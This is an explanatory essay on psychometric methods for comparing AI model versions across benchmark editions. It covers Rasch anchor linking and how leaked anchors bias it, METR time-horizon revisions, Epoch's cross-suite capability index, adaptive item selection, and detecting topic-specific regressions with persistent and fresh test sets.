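In a Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If a tester fits two editions of a suite separately, each gets its own zero, and the estimates can't be compared directly. Anchor items, which the tester keeps in both editions, let the tester convert one scale to the other.

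| Anchor | Difficulty, first edition | Difficulty, second edition | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The old version has an ability of 0.5 on the first edition, and the new version has an ability of 0.3 on the second. The anchors' difficulties are 0.8 lower on the second edition, so the tester has to add 0.8 to every estimate from that edition. This puts the new version's ability at 1.1, a gain of 0.6 over the old version, even though its unadjusted ability was lower. On an item with a difficulty of 0.5, the old version would succeed half the time and the new one 65 per cent of the time.

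Now suppose anchor C has leaked to the models that take the second edition. It looks much easier there than it is, with a difficulty of −1.0 instead of 0.2. Its shift is now 2.0, which raises the average of the three shifts from 0.8 to 1.2. The new version's ability becomes 1.5, and its gain becomes 1.0 instead of 0.6.

The extra 0.4 shifts every estimate on the second edition, including those for the fresh items and for later versions that never saw C. If the tester drops C and links a third edition through the second edition's fresh items, the third edition will have the same error. Two versions scored after the leak can still be compared correctly with each other, because both scores include the same 0.4. Every comparison with a version scored on the first edition stays wrong until somebody finds the leak and refits the scale.

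Taking the median shift instead of the average would have ignored C and given 0.8. The median protects against a few bad anchors but fails once most have leaked. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) fits the conversion to all the anchors together, which requires only that they hold steady in aggregate. Random drifts in both directions meet that condition, but leaks don't because they all make items look easier. The method also carries the uncertainty of the conversion into the final ability estimates. A tester who treats the shift as exact will report error bars that are too narrow.

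*Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, tested this on results from about 400 language models, adding test sets to a suite one at a time while holding the old anchors' difficulties fixed. With 100 anchors per set, the method predicted a model's score on a whole set to within 2 to 3 points. That error is small enough for ranking hundreds of models, but it may be larger than the difference between two successive versions. Averaging 100 random items ranked the models almost as well. On a suite of six sets, its rank correlation with the full results was 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the anchored method, and on the subjects of the MMLU exam both reached 0.98.

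The method also needs many reference models. On the six-set suite, results were unstable with 25 models, and the errors stabilized only at about 100. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation tools that can handle large suites may give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few models or their abilities cluster. The shop has only two versions, so it can't estimate difficulties at all. It should stick to a rotating panel, with new requests drawn by the same rule as the old ones.

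### When a published measure changes edition

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which put the same model at 320 minutes. The new suite had 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them lasted eight hours or more, up from 14. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise in the runs, and only a small share to new testing software.

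In March METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less. A full 20 per cent would reduce a horizon of 320 minutes to 256, below the original figure. Suppose a model's horizon was 300 minutes before the fix and would be 240 after it, and its successor, tested only after the fix, has a horizon of 288. A reader who compares 288 with the published 300 sees a small decline, although the successor's horizon is 20 per cent longer when both are calculated the new way. This kind of revision is the easiest to handle because the organisation can recalculate horizons from stored results without running any model again.

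A new edition may also stretch the scale instead of shifting it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both editions and fitted

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β were 1, the new edition would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor, and growth rates would be unaffected. Costa's estimate is 1.21, so two models whose horizons differ fourfold on the old edition would differ about 5.3-fold on the new one. Joining old values for early models to new values for recent ones could therefore distort the apparent rate of progress. The evidence is thin, because the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39 and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10 per cent departure from 1 would take about 31 shared models. The same problem will arise again, because METR (2026) describes the expanded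 suite as nearly saturated and says it needs longer tasks.

Composite scores change for the same reason. Artificial Analysis, which averages results from several suites into its Intelligence Index, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 61 on one edition and 53 on the next, in September 2026. A successor that scored 57 on the newer edition would have looked worse than GPT-6 Astra if compared with its old score of 61, even though it was four points ahead on the same edition.

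In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems of Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath mathematics suite, with a corrected set of 43. The update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Such corrections can change a model's score without any change in the model. If a model had solved 20 of 50 problems and a tester then removed seven defective ones that it had failed, its score would rise from 40 to 47 per cent.

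How a tester should handle the old model version's results depends on the correction. If a problem was removed, the tester should drop its result from both versions' scores. If only the answer key was wrong, the tester can regrade the saved answers. A reworded problem is a new item, which counts towards the comparison only if the old version answers it too. All of this requires answers saved item by item.

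### Joining suites through the models they share

Most models have taken only some of the well-known suites. Models from 2023 would score close to zero on Tier 4, and nobody learns much from giving a current model school arithmetic. The Epoch Capabilities Index still places old and new models on one scale. Its method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), treats a whole suite roughly as item response theory treats an item. The expected score of model m on suite s is

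1 / (1 + e^(−a(s) × (C(m) − D(s))))

where C is the model's capability, D is the suite's difficulty and a is its slope. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

An invented example, with every slope set to 1, shows how this links suites that have no items in common. On an easy suite, an old model scores 50 per cent and a middle model scores 73 per cent, so the formula places the middle model 1 unit above the old one. On a hard suite, the middle model scores 12 per cent and a recent model scores 50 per cent, which places the recent model 2 units above the middle one. The recent model is therefore 3 units above the old one, although the two were never run on the same suite.

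In this design, the shared models serve as anchor items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the same principle to join subsets of a single suite, and notes that it suits language models because, unlike people, every model can answer every item. Leaked answers are a weakness here too. If the middle model had seen the easy suite's answers, its ability would be overestimated. Its score of 12 per cent on the hard suite would then make that suite look harder than it is, and the recent model's ability would be overestimated as well.

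Since the program fits all the values together, new data can also change old ones. Epoch listed OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one. The shift is tiny, but comparisons across versions are safer when all the values come from one table.

The formula uses an S-shaped curve because scores can't go below zero or above 100 per cent. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which joins suites in a similar way, gives each one its own rising curve that flattens near both ends. The choice of curve can affect the conclusion. Costa compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages, which suggests a stretched scale, but 0.98 in log-odds, the formula's units, which suggests a plain shift. Six models are too few to establish which description is right.

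### Choosing items to suit the version

Once a tester knows how hard each item is, different model versions can take different items and still get scores on one scale. Fluid Benchmarking, a method from Hofmann and colleagues, works much like some computerised school exams. It starts with an item of average difficulty, estimates the model's ability from the answer, and picks the next item to suit that estimate. It keeps updating the estimate and picking items until the model has answered a set number of them.

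To choose an item, the program calculates its Fisher information, a measure of how much the answer would narrow the estimate:

a² × p × (1 − p)

With a discrimination of 1, an item that the model has an even chance of solving provides 0.25 units of Fisher information. An item 3 units easier, which the model would solve 95 per cent of the time, provides 0.045, so it takes more than five such items to provide as much information as one well-matched item.

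The researchers estimated item difficulties from the public results of 102 models. They then tested each of six other models on six suites, at between 61 and 94 points during pre-training. The table separates the effect of scoring by ability from that of choosing the items. Ranking error is the distance between a model's ranks on two suites meant to test the same skill. Jitter is how much a score fluctuates between successive points in training.

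| Method | Ranking error, 10 items | Ranking error, 500 items | Jitter, 10 items | Jitter, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Chosen items, ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, nearly all the small improvement in ranking comes from scoring by ability, while the large reduction in jitter, which makes small changes easier to see, comes from choosing the items. The gain depends on versions taking different items, or far fewer of them. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) reports that Rasch ability is effectively identical to the usual scores when models all take the same test.

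The price for version testing is that nobody can count negative flips between versions that answered different items.

The difficulty estimates also go out of date. Items that none of the 102 models solved all received the same maximum difficulty, so a version that can solve them is beyond the scale's range. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly refitting the estimates with results from newer models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) instead generates new items when a model falls outside the range of its anchors, and places them on the existing scale.

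### When a version improves on some topics and declines on others

In their simplest form, all these methods describe a version by one number. They assume that a more able version has a better chance of answering each item correctly, and that the items keep the same order of difficulty for every version. An update that helps with some topics and hurts others breaks both assumptions. Cacioli's results, in which Qwen 3 beat its predecessor in three subjects but did worse in law, suggest that such updates are common.

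Adaptive selection can then fail badly. Suppose the shop has a large bank of requests, where the easier ones are mostly about clothing and the harder ones mostly about electronics. The old version has an ability of 1 on both topics. An update raises its ability on electronics to 2 and lowers it on clothing to 0.

If the first few items happen to be about electronics, the new version does well and the program moves on to harder requests, nearly all about electronics. The version gets about half of these right, and the program reports an ability of 2. If the first few items are about clothing, the program moves down to easier requests, nearly all about clothing, and reports an ability of 0. The same update looks like a clear gain in one case and a clear loss in the other, with a small error bar both times. Starting with the same item every time, as Fluid Benchmarking does, would make the result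 more repeatable but not more accurate.

The published tests provide little evidence about this danger because they were run on models during pre-training, when a model tends to get better at most things together and a single ability score fits well. Hofmann and colleagues think the method could also help when developers fine-tune a model after pre-training, but they didn't test that.

The program strongly favours items with high discrimination, meaning those that stronger models pass and weaker ones fail. This helps it avoid faulty questions. About 0.75 in every 100 MMLU questions picked at random were mislabelled, but only 0.01 in every 100 picked by the program. However, if fairness to angry customers has little to do with general ability, requests that test it will also have low discrimination, and the program will rarely choose them. *Position* (2025) also points out that two versions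 with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates because items are weighted unequally.

The tester can set quotas so that every version gets the same mix of topics, or estimate a separate ability for each topic. Choosing the topics takes judgement. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses three abilities to describe safety test results, and *Growing Pains* also allows for several. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from statistical models with several abilities, so they fitted one ability per suite. Anchor items also need a balanced mix of topics. If most anchors concern electronics, an update that helps only with electronics will look like a general improvement.

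Testers can look for items that are easier or harder for one group than the group's ability predicts, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) estimates this for families of language models and builds scores from the items that show the least of it. Such items make good anchors because they work the same way for every group. They would be a poor choice for detecting version change, because selecting them leaves out items that have become unexpectedly hard for the new version, and those items may show the regression the tester is looking for.

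### A persistent set and a fresh set

A simpler mixed design keeps the two kinds of items separate and reports a result for each. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose testing every update on a persistent regression set and on a fresh set whose items differ from earlier ones. For the shop, the persistent set would be its old requests and past failures, and the fresh set would be last week's requests, especially unusual ones. The two results don't have to be put on a common scale, so leaked items in one set can't distort the result for the other.

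The proposal comes with a measure of drift:

D = probability that g(old, x) ≠ g(new, x)

Here g is the type of outcome on request x, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The shop's versions disagreed on 22 of 200 requests, so D is 0.11. Like churn, D counts changes in both directions. Abbas and colleagues inspect the requests where the versions disagree rather than counting them all as failures. D misses changes that don't affect the outcome type, such as a refund granted for the wrong amount, so they pair it with correctness scores.

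Abbas and colleagues call their paper conceptual and report no experiment. No one appears to have published a trial that compares a mixed design with a fixed suite and with fresh items alone, on the same versions and at the same cost. Habba and colleagues come closest, but they simulated a growing suite by adding existing test sets in random order, so their results don't show what happens when anchors leak between editions.

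A proper trial would compare the designs on a series of model versions with planted changes, some broad and some confined to one topic, using the same number of answers for each design. The researchers would deliberately leak some of the retained items, then count each design's false alarms and the planted changes it detected.
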